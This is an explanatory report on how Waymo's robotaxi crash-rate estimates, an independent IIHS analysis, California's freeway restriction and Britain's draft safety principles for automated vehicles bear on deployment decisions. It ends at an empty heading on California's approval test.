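# How institutions turn technical risk estimates into decisions about deploying AI

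## What a risk estimate says and what a deployment decision needs

A risk estimate gives the likelihood and severity of a harm, the exposure it covers and the uncertainty. Companies and public agencies produce such estimates for AI systems, as they long have for aircraft and nuclear reactors. A deployment decision is a choice to allow a system in real use, restrict it, suspend it or withdraw it. Regulators make many of these decisions, and journalists, insurers and courts influence them.

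An estimate and a decision can seem to contradict each other. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was reporting 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the same cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026), published in the magazine Fortune, draws this contrast. As far as anyone has shown, both the company's number and the agency's order are sound.

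### The parts of an estimate

Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm together with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from an international guide for writers of safety standards and applies it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives the expected damage as E(d) = p × d, where p is the probability of the event per year and d is the damage in euros, so the risk is in euros per year.

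Multiplying probability by loss gives a convenient single number, but it merges cases that most people would want to keep apart. A one-in-ten yearly chance of losing €1,000 and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing €1 million both come to €100 a year, yet a household could easily absorb the first loss and never recover from the second. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) instead define risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences, and extend the definition to cover uncertainty about these elements.

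A usable risk estimate has to specify the hazard, probability, severity and exposure. Suppose a parent is deciding whether a ten-year-old may cycle to school, and the town has counted four children hurt badly enough to see a doctor in 200,000 bicycle trips to school (the numbers are invented). The hazard, the thing that can do the harm, is moving traffic. The probability is 2 injuries per 100,000 trips. The severity is "badly enough to see a doctor", which covers both a sprained wrist and far worse injuries. Exposure is the amount of the risky activity, and a child who makes 400 trips a year has a little under a 1% chance of such an injury each year.

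Whether that is a lot depends on the benchmark, the rate used for comparison. If children who walk get hurt 3 times per 100,000 trips, cycling looks a third safer. But four injuries is a small count, and a standard method for rare events gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that the data leave plausible) of about 0.5 to 5 per 100,000. The walking rate is well inside that range, so the town can't tell which is safer. The estimate also has a scope, the conditions that the count covers. If the town counted only on dry summer days, the parent has learned very little about the risk on a wet January morning.

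Waymo reports on its safety page 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure comes from police records, which the company adjusts for unreported crashes. The percentage reduction depends heavily on this human benchmark. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix (0.56) than in San Francisco (0.67), yet the reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, because human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many such crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. The company publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to make one meaningful.

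Scope explains a good part of the November puzzle. The comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, and its human benchmark also excludes freeways. The 82% figure is therefore not evidence, in either direction, about the roads covered by the DMV's order. Reimer, a scientist at MIT's AgeLab who studies automated vehicles, raised a different concern about scope with Sataua: Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by earlier versions. Waymo replies, in effect, that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group to support a conclusion, which is true but doesn't resolve Reimer's concern.

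### The parts of a decision

The parent now has the town's numbers but still has to decide. The parent has to settle how much risk is tolerable, which engineers call the acceptance criterion. It might be "no worse than walking" or "as safe as the car". Somebody must have the authority to choose, whether that is the parent, the school, or a council that closes the road to bicycles. Somebody must also carry the burden of proof, so either the child has to show that she can handle the junction or the parent has to show that she can't. A default, such as going by car, holds while the evidence is unclear, and when the evidence is thin the default often is the decision. The two possible mistakes also affect different people. The child gets hurt if the parent wrongly says yes, while a wrong no means that the child loses some freedom, the parent loses half an hour a day, and everyone else gets one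 more car outside the school gate.

California splits authority over driverless taxis between the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission, and a company has to satisfy both. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (August 2026), a division of the commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle platform, both of which the DMV had approved. Waymo therefore bears the burden of proof before launch, and its cars can't carry passengers in the new area without approval.

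The freeway order also put the burden of proof on Waymo. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), the restriction lasts until the company demonstrates to the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Jonathan Groveman, the department's spokesman, attributed the hazard to "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people are working. His statement includes no crash rate or numerical limit, so an outsider can't tell how much lower the risk would have to be for the DMV to accept it.

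### Assessing a risk and accepting it

Writers on regulation have long separated assessing a risk from accepting it. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which advised US agencies on regulating chronic hazards, distinguished the scientific work of estimating a harm from the policy work of deciding what to do about it. The standards that Ziosi and colleagues survey similarly separate risk analysis, which establishes consequences and likelihood, from risk evaluation, which compares the result with criteria the organisation set at the planning stage. An organisation that sees the estimate before setting its criteria can choose criteria that the estimate already meets.

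Some industries have written down their criteria for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A common rule for risks between such limits is that operators must reduce them to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. People chose these limits, and no measurement of a reactor could have produced them. It also matters who chooses. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas the developers of frontier AI models mostly apply their own thresholds.

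The same estimate can pass one criterion and fail another. Under GAMAB, a principle used in European transport regulation, a new system may add no more risk than the existing state of the art. Waymo's injury rate on city streets easily meets that standard. Reimer told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. If a magnitude is a factor of ten, Waymo's injury rate falls short, at about 5.6 times lower than the human rate. Its serious injury rate is about 19 times lower, which is more than one factor of ten but less than two. Whether a system meets ALARP also depends on whether there is a practicable fix that the company has not yet made, and an average crash rate has almost no bearing on that.

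Waymo explains on its page that the crash comparison is not meant to establish a reasonable level of safety. For that, the company relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo checks the safety case against its own acceptance criteria before each release.

A deployment decision depends on how officials weigh the possible harms as well as on the risk estimate. Suppose an official estimates that a self-driving system has probability p of being more dangerous than the human drivers it would replace. Allowing a dangerous system does harm A, and refusing a safe one does harm R, because human drivers go on causing injuries. The expected harm is pA from allowing the system and (1 − p)R from refusing it, so allowing it does less expected harm when p is below R/(A + R). An official who weighs the two harms equally should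 allow the system when p is under 50%, while one who considers a bad approval nine times worse should allow it only when p is under 10%. If p is 20%, the first official should allow the system and the second should refuse it, even though they have the same evidence.

The formula also adds A to R as if the same people bore both, but different people do. A construction crew in a closed freeway lane is at risk from the car but gets no ride and no share of the fares. A refusal harms the people whom human drivers will hit instead, and nobody can identify them, even afterwards. Waymo argues on their behalf, citing a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a strong argument against demanding perfection but a much weaker one against the freeway order, because RAND compared releasing with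 waiting, and California did something in between. The city service, at more than half a million rides a week, kept running while Waymo worked on a known fault.

The line between assessing and accepting risk is also less clear than the 1983 scheme suggests, because people who produce estimates make value judgements. Waymo compares its cars with all the human drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones. In other research it uses a tougher comparison, an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict. It says it can't turn this into a crash-rate benchmark because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Someone who thinks a driverless car should match a sober, attentive person will find the 82% too favourable, but can't work out by how much. Choosing the benchmark, a seemingly technical step, therefore settles part of what will count as good enough.

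### Uncertainty absorption

Most people who act on a risk estimate never see the evidence for it. In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon gave the name "uncertainty absorption" to the process in which members of an organisation draw inferences from a body of evidence and pass on the inferences "instead of the evidence itself". In their example, retold by Hansen and Borch (2021) in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, someone turns a mass of questionnaires into statistical tables. The recipient can check whether the tables are consistent with each other and with other reports, but can do little to judge whether they are correct. The recipient therefore has to rely on trust in the source and any knowledge of its biases.

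This is mostly a good thing, because no official could read through the record of 271 million miles of driving, and an agency in which everybody re-examined everything would never act. But each step loses information. Waymo turns individual crash reports into rates with confidence intervals, and then turns the rates into "82% fewer". The headline over Sataua's article, that the robotaxis crash "far less than humans", omits both the intervals and the restriction to surface streets. A reader who knows only the headline and then hears about the freeway order may well conclude that somebody is lying. The government's "imminent hazard" is also a conclusion, and Groveman's statement leaves out how many freeway miles the cars had covered without trouble.

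*Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that some experts leave uncertainty out because they feel that spelling it out would convey more precision than they have. The decision-maker then has to guess how strong the evidence is. Ziosi and colleagues point to the opposite danger, that a single score hides the uncertainty and looks more exact than it is. Reducing one uncertainty can also create another. From 182 interviews in the finance industry, Hansen and Borch concluded that firms using machine learning to reduce their uncertainty about markets were acquiring a new uncertainty, because nobody could fully explain how the models reached their predictions.

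Passing the uncertainty along would not be enough, since the recipient must also know what to do with it. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of work on large language models, found a reasonable body of research on how individual users respond when a system displays its uncertainty, but much less on institutions. Even where uncertainty appears in audit records or validation evidence, the literature offers little guidance on how it should change a review threshold or the conditions of deployment.

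Institutions want different things from a risk figure. A regulator asks whether the risk is low enough, under the law it administers, for the system to operate in a particular place, and on what conditions. Journalists want to know whether the figure is news and what it means for their readers. An insurer wants to know what a year of claims will cost and what premium would cover them. A court has to decide whether a particular defendant is legally responsible for a particular person's injury. The 82% figure is of limited help to the court because Waymo counts every crash regardless of who caused it and leaves the legal determination of fault to others.

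## How the crash rate of driverless cars is estimated

Waymo's 82% comes from four counts: its own cars' injury crashes and miles, and human drivers' injury crashes and miles. Waymo knows its own mileage almost exactly because the cars log it. Through June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 92 million of them in Phoenix, 82 million around San Francisco, 67 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The crashes come from reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo counts a crash if anyone involved, inside its car or out, was allegedly injured. That gives about 182 crashes, or 0.67 per million miles.

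Human drivers in the same places had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, after the adjustments described below. At that rate, average human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's cars had 182, so Waymo says it avoided 841 crashes, a reduction of 82%. The 841 is an estimate based on this comparison, since avoided crashes can't be observed.

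Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. If a driverless car covers 100 miles and then hits a car from outside the fleet, the fleet's rate is also one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing that with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles would make the driverless car look twice as dangerous. The mistake is easy to make because agencies often publish the number of crashes. In 2022 the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so the human rate was 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

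### The adjustments to the human rate

The simplest adjustment is to leave freeways out of the human record. Across the 50 largest US urban areas, human drivers have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). Including freeways would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are where the robotaxis work.

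Streets within a city also differ, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars go. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them Waymo employees, divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated a human crash rate for each cell. Their benchmark is the average of those rates, weighted by Waymo's mileage:

benchmark = Σ(mₛ × rₛ) / Σmₛ

Here mₛ is the number of miles Waymo drove in cell s and rₛ is the human crash rate there. In a hypothetical county with two cells, human drivers have 1 injury crash per million miles in the quiet cell and 5 in the busy one. They do 80% of their driving in the quiet cell, so their average is 1.8. A taxi fleet that splits its miles evenly between the cells should be compared with a benchmark of 3.0, the rate human drivers would have if they split their miles the same way.

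For Waymo's 21.9 million miles through June 2024, the weighting raised the injury benchmark by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. The weighting can also lower the benchmark. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 miles in San Francisco in the Sunset, a southwestern neighbourhood where human drivers crash less often, so the weighting initially lowered the benchmark below the city average.

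The last adjustment accounts for crashes that the police don't know about. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, whereas Waymo has to report its own. The company therefore divides the human count by 0.68, the estimated share of injury crashes that are reported.

The headline figure doesn't account for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Robotaxis drive a lot late at night, when human drivers crash most. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used hourly traffic data to adjust for this over the 127 million miles that Waymo had driven by September 2025. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were roughly two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times the average at weekends. Against a human benchmark matched for place and hour, the reduction in injury crashes was again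 82%, with a confidence interval of 77% to 88%, so leaving out the hour doesn't seem to distort the headline figure much.

### What one correction does to the headline

Without the correction for under-reporting, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56. The estimated reduction in crashes then falls from about 82% to 1 − 0.67/2.56, or about 74%, and the number of avoided crashes falls from 841 to roughly 510, a drop of almost 40%. A press release that leads with the number of avoided crashes therefore depends much more heavily on the correction than one that leads with the percentage.

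Chance is very unlikely to produce such a shift. With about 182 crashes, random variation alone puts the reduction between 79% and 85%, and 74% is outside that range. The interval accounts for random variation in the crash counts but not for uncertainty about whether a national estimate of 32% is right for Phoenix. Waymo concedes that it can't easily calculate an interval for the correction, and that under-reporting may vary from place to place.

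Some correction is still needed because the police don't hear about every injury. Crashes in which an airbag deployed provide a useful check. Waymo compares these without correcting for under-reporting, and the reduction is also 82%. Whether an airbag deployed is less open to dispute than whether someone had a minor injury such as a sore neck.

### A second estimate from the same federal reports

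The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers, addressed the reporting problem by removing trivial incidents from the driverless record and leaving the police record of human drivers' crashes unchanged.

Many minor crashes had to be removed from the data. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. The agency mainly wanted to find defects and order recalls. Until it amended the order in June 2025, the rules covered almost any physical contact. One company had to report that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, which a human driver would not have reported.

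*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts with 1,692 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports on one crash, and sometimes two companies report the same one, so removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The study then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, weren't crashes, or happened while a person was driving. It also excluded two with unusable narratives, which left 736.

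The researchers then read each narrative and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They tried to ignore the car's expensive sensors and company branding. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases on which they disagreed. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, which make up 22% of the 736 incidents.

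These are subjective judgements, and the narratives are often vague or partly blacked out. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the federal record. They found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases, so the coding does reflect real differences between cases. They also took the result as a sign that their method was conservative. That is less convincing, because the percentages imply about 180 incidents with some police involvement, slightly more than the 159 that the researchers kept. However, "involvement" may mean only that an officer turned up.

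Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so its crash rate is the only one that could be calculated. Its driverless cars were in 64 of the 159 crashes and drove about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers, with a confidence interval of about 60% to 75%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, but this estimate is based on only 14 Waymo crashes, and its confidence interval is 68% to 89%.

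The institute and the company almost agree on injuries, at 81% and 82%, but the rates behind those percentages are much further apart. The table gives injury crashes per million miles, with the company's figures through June 2026 and the institute's through December 2024.

| | Human drivers, company's method | Human drivers, institute's method | Waymo cars, company's method | Waymo cars, institute's method | Reduction, company | Reduction, institute |
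|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 71% | 81% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 90% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 65% | 77% |
| All cities | 3.77 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 82% | 81% |

The institute's estimate of Waymo's crash rate is less than half the company's, partly because the researchers usually left out cases in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene, which Waymo counts. The institute's estimate for human drivers is also lower, because it didn't add unreported crashes or weight the streets. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's estimate for human drivers is about 1.45 times the institute's, close to the factor of 1.47 that Waymo uses to correct for under-reporting.

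Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71, more than five times the institute's 1.27. Undoing both corrections, with the 2024 street weighting, lowers Waymo's figure to about 3.3. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap. Waymo's benchmark covers San Francisco itself, while the institute's covers the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's cars drove in the dense city, so the company's choice of area looks like the better match. The institute chose the wider area because federal mileage data already exist for it, and anyone can repeat the calculation without extra assumptions.

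San Francisco also produced the institute's least favorable result for Waymo, only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of any severity. California's records may be part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues point out that the state's database must include crashes with injuries, but some police agencies send in few or no reports of other crashes. In the institute's data, 53% of the human crash involvements around San Francisco were in injury crashes, compared with 29% in Phoenix. This gap seems more likely to come from missing records of minor human crashes than from Bay Area drivers having so few of them. If so, 35% is too low, because Waymo's minor crashes are still counted.

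The institute's overall figure is 68%, lower than its injury figure of 81%, partly because a driverless car can't do much about the driver behind it. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often, and that 40% reduction could be due to chance. Many of these bumps hurt nobody. In addition, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with someone aboard. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes.

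The two estimates are not fully independent. The institute had to get Waymo's mileage from Waymo, and people from both organisations have worked together on methods. Waymo staff, Teoh and Kidd all contributed to *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), which recommends how to carry out studies of this kind. But the institute used its own data on human drivers and judged the crashes itself, and researchers who work from insurance claims have also found large reductions.

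### Why deaths take so many miles

Injury crashes happen often enough to count, but deaths are much rarer. The US had 39,345 road deaths over 3.3 trillion miles in 2024, or 1.20 per 100 million miles, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. A new fleet may drive for years without a fatal crash, and it isn't obvious how much that proves about its safety.

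Suppose the true rate is r fatal crashes per mile, and each mile carries the same small risk, independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without any fatal crash is then e^(−rn). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives n miles with no events, the data rule out event rates above about 3/n. To show that its death rate is no higher than 1.20 per 100 million miles, the fleet has to drive 250 million miles (3 divided by 0.000000012) without a death.

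The absence of fatal crashes over a shorter distance is weak evidence of safety. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human-driven vehicles in the same areas were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and have about a one in three chance of having none. Waymo's record was therefore quite compatible with a fatal crash rate equal to that of human-driven vehicles.

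At the same rate, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in two (a hypothetical number), the result would just miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This helps explain why Waymo has no separate comparison for deaths, which it includes for now in its category of serious injury or worse.

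Proving a modest improvement is harder still. Suppose a fleet's true rate is 0.96 deaths per 100 million miles, 20% below the national average of 1.20. After k deaths, the upper bound is roughly the observed rate times (1 + 1.645/√k), so k has to reach about 43 before the bound drops below the national average. At the fleet's true rate, that takes 4.5 billion miles, about 17 times what Waymo has driven. Large differences can be detected in far fewer miles, which is why the injury result is already clear.

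The mileage needed also depends on which human drivers the fleet is compared with. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston, and the national average is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. Since the mileage needed is 3 divided by the benchmark rate, a fleet would need about three times as many miles without a fatal crash as the national figure suggests to show that it matches human drivers in Boston, and only about a third as many in Memphis.

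### Freeways, new software and missing miles

Freeways are safer per mile than city streets, so a fleet would have to drive even farther on them to show that it matches human drivers, about 2.3 times as far for fatal crashes. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides the human benchmarks for that comparison.

Software changes are a less obvious limit on the estimate. More than half of Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven in the nine months after September 2025, when the total was 127 million. This somewhat weakens Reimer's objection that many of the miles belong to earlier versions. The estimated reduction in injury crashes has also been steady. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites 80% at 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% at both 127 million and 271 million.

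A cumulative crash rate is a good measure of the whole programme's record so far, but a steady rate is weak evidence about any particular release and a very poor way to detect a new problem. In those nine months Waymo drove about 3.7 million miles a week. Suppose a bad update had doubled the injury crash rate for two weeks before engineers noticed. The fleet would have had about ten injury crashes in that time instead of five, the total would have risen from 182 to 187, and the headline figure would still have been 82%.

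For other companies, even the cumulative crash rate is unavailable, because the federal order requires them to report crashes but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues judged that 41 driverless crashes involving Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, were serious enough to report to the police. They couldn't tell whether that number was high because they didn't have Cruise's mileage.

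Raw incident counts can mislead because they don't account for miles driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 537 driverless incidents in the federal data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and classed the trend in harm as increasing. Waymo, which files about two thirds of the reports, drove about 40 million driverless miles in 2024 and, by interpolation between its published milestones, about 120 million in 2025. Its mileage therefore roughly tripled while total reported incidents less than doubled. Even this comparison is rough, because the June 2025 amendment raised the threshold for reporting property damage, which removed some minor incidents from the later count.

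*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files reports. But it would not reveal that a company had ten times too many crashes if the mix was ordinary.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and location, and to publish its data so that researchers can easily find the best record of each crash. They doubt that anyone can keep reading crash narratives by hand as fleets grow. Waymo's researchers also want developers to release their mileage, as Waymo already does. IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but warns in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring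 of a large-scale expansion".

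## How vehicle regulators decide before launch and after an incident

A fleet has to drive a long way before anyone can measure its crash rate. Regulators have to decide whether to allow a new vehicle on the road before then, and they may have to act on a dangerous fault long before it changes the crash rate. Britain is writing its rules for approving self-driving vehicles. California, where driverless taxis already carry passengers, spent much of 2026 dealing with a fault in them.

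### Britain's choice of a standard

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle that passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must be designed or adapted to travel autonomously and be able to do so safely and legally. The Act doesn't define "safely" in detail. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, to which the secretary must have "particular regard". The Department for Transport published a draft statement in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation dated 17 June.

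The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise governments on law reform, spent four years reviewing the regulation of self-driving vehicles and proposed three possible safety standards. A self-driving vehicle would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver.

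Suppose a child runs into the road from behind a parked van and a self-driving car hits her. Under the average-driver standard, the collision adds one crash to the total that is compared with the total for human drivers. Under the fault-accident standard, an assessor would ask whether the car was to blame, and someone reading the standard strictly might fail any car that was ever at fault. Under the competent and careful driver standard, an assessor would ask whether a good driver would already have slowed down beside the parked van.

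Everyone who answered the Commissions' consultation agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The Commissions set out the options, and in January 2022 they recommended a law requiring the transport secretary to publish a safety standard. This left the minister to decide how much risk to accept.

The government proposed "competent and careful" human driving as the safety standard for automated vehicles. Of respondents, 56% were in favour and 39% against. Parliament then made this standard a minimum, requiring the principles to aim for safety equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. By 2026 the open question was whether to ask for more than the minimum.

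Britain's Department for Transport proposes not to hold self-driving vehicles to a higher standard than that of a careful and competent human driver. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that many of the behaviours people listed as "higher than careful and competent" were ones they had also listed as careful and competent. A draft United Nations regulation, which could take effect in early 2027, also uses the competent and careful driver as its standard, so a stricter British rule would mean extra requirements for manufacturers. The department expects that to delay the vehicles and the safety benefits it hopes they will bring.

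Some respondents thought the "careful and competent" standard was not ambitious enough for machines that don't get tired or drunk. A DG Cities report on public acceptance, which the department cites, found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. But one respondent worried that very cautious vehicles would provoke aggressive driving from the humans around them.

The argument about delay depends on the size of the expected benefit, and the department has no figure for that. It reasons that a careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. That is surely right, but it doesn't establish how much safer. The department also notes that human error contributed to 88% of the collisions recorded in Britain in 2020. Automated vehicles wouldn't prevent all of those, since they can make mistakes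 of their own, and the department accepts that they may bring different risks.

### Why the draft has no numerical target

One respondent and one member of the public suggested a numerical standard, such as requiring vehicles to have x% fewer collisions than human drivers or to be about as safe as the safest y% of drivers. The department rejected the idea because there was too little data and no good benchmark, and because results would arrive only after approval.

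How much the shortage of data matters depends on the harm being measured. A fleet needs to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it matches the US average. A British trial of 100 cars, each covering 40,000 miles a year, would take more than 60 years to drive that far. Injury crashes are far more common. Waymo uses a rate of 3.77 per million miles for human drivers in its American cities. At that rate, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over one year of the same trial. A fleet as good as Waymo's would have about three, and chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that wide. The shortage of data is therefore an overwhelming objection for deaths and small improvements, but a much weaker one for a large reduction in injuries.

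The human benchmark is harder to set because crash rates vary by type of road, the department has too little data for many localities, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. The department thinks the recording problems barely affect the national trend but make local comparisons unreliable. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate at 6.71 per million miles, while the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety puts it at 1.27. A rule requiring "half the human rate" would therefore set the limit at either 3.36 or 0.64. Waymo's own figure for its cars there is 0.67, which would easily meet the first limit and narrowly miss the second. A numerical target therefore has to specify how the human rate is calculated, and whoever chooses that method largely determines how strict the target is.

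Even perfect crash data would come too late for the authorisation decision, because a company can't collect enough of it until its vehicles are on the road in large numbers, and it needs authorisation to put them there. The transport secretary would have to decide before knowing whether the vehicle met the target.

This last objection applies to approval but not to later monitoring. The Act requires the secretary to monitor the fleet and publish a yearly report, including on whether the vehicles are making British roads safer. Crash numbers are well suited to measuring this. The government is also willing to set targets where it has enough data. Its road safety strategy of January 2026 aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by 65% by 2035.

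### The ten principles

In place of a number, the draft has ten principles, most of which describe how a vehicle should behave. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
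6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits for which their makers designed them
10. suit the territory in which they will operate

An examiner can watch for most of these in simulation, on a test track or on the road before the vehicle carries paying passengers. Two British agencies, one responsible for driving tests and the other for approving vehicles, have adapted the driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles, at first for commercial pilots. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems. Its model of a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

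The department's sixth principle is that an overall improvement shouldn't come at the expense of any group of road users. If a vehicle halved injuries to people in cars but hit more cyclists than human drivers do, its total injury figures could still look excellent.

The department considers that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles collectively will be as safe as careful and competent drivers, and the roads will be safer. This inference is reasonable for people because they generalise in familiar ways. An examiner who watches a learner deal sensibly with a few junctions can assume that she will recognise the next one. Software may not generalise in the same way. A car could drive correctly through a hundred sets of roadworks and fail at the next because the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The UN regulation would address some of this risk through separate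 checks on the manufacturer, requiring a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring of vehicles in service. But the more a regulator relies on behaviour, the more it matters which situations the examiners choose to test.

### What the department did with Waymo's figures

The department used Waymo's record as evidence that the technology can be safe, but did not base the standard on it. It cited the company's research on 56.7 million miles driven to January 2025, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. It also cited a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The department concluded that current vehicles do better on average than an average human driver, but cautioned that the findings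 come from one operator and that none of the driving was in the UK.

The department gives the percentages without confidence intervals and writes that the fleet "caused" the reduction in serious injuries, although the figure comes from a comparison with an estimated human rate. A minister who reads only the consultation will not learn how few serious crashes the 85% is based on. This does little harm because the department uses the figures to support only a modest claim.

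The tenth principle would make it hard for a company to rely on such figures when applying. Under it, any comparison with human drivers should use comparable places and circumstances, and drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo's 82% figure compares its cars with American drivers of every kind, including drunk ones. Although Waymo has the most driverless data of any company, it doesn't yet have a crash-rate benchmark for sober, attentive drivers. Applicants will probably have to compare behaviour instead, for instance by testing whether a model of an attentive driver would have braked sooner in the same situation.

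Members of the public also described the "careful and competent" standard in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and driving at a suitable speed, and said little about crash statistics. The department had commissioned six workshops in three places to hear their views. *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes the workshops as deliberative, meaning that participants learn about the subject and discuss the trade-offs before reaching a view. Participants gave the standard moderate support, and support was stronger once they understood that it is higher than average driving, but many found the phrase ambiguous. One suggestion, which other participants liked, was to use the advanced driving exam as the benchmark.

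Six workshops can't show what share of the country holds a view, but they do show that engineers and the public describe safety differently. Someone who thinks safe driving is about how a driver behaves may hear "82% fewer injury crashes" and still want to know whether the car stops when a police officer tells it to.

### California's approval test

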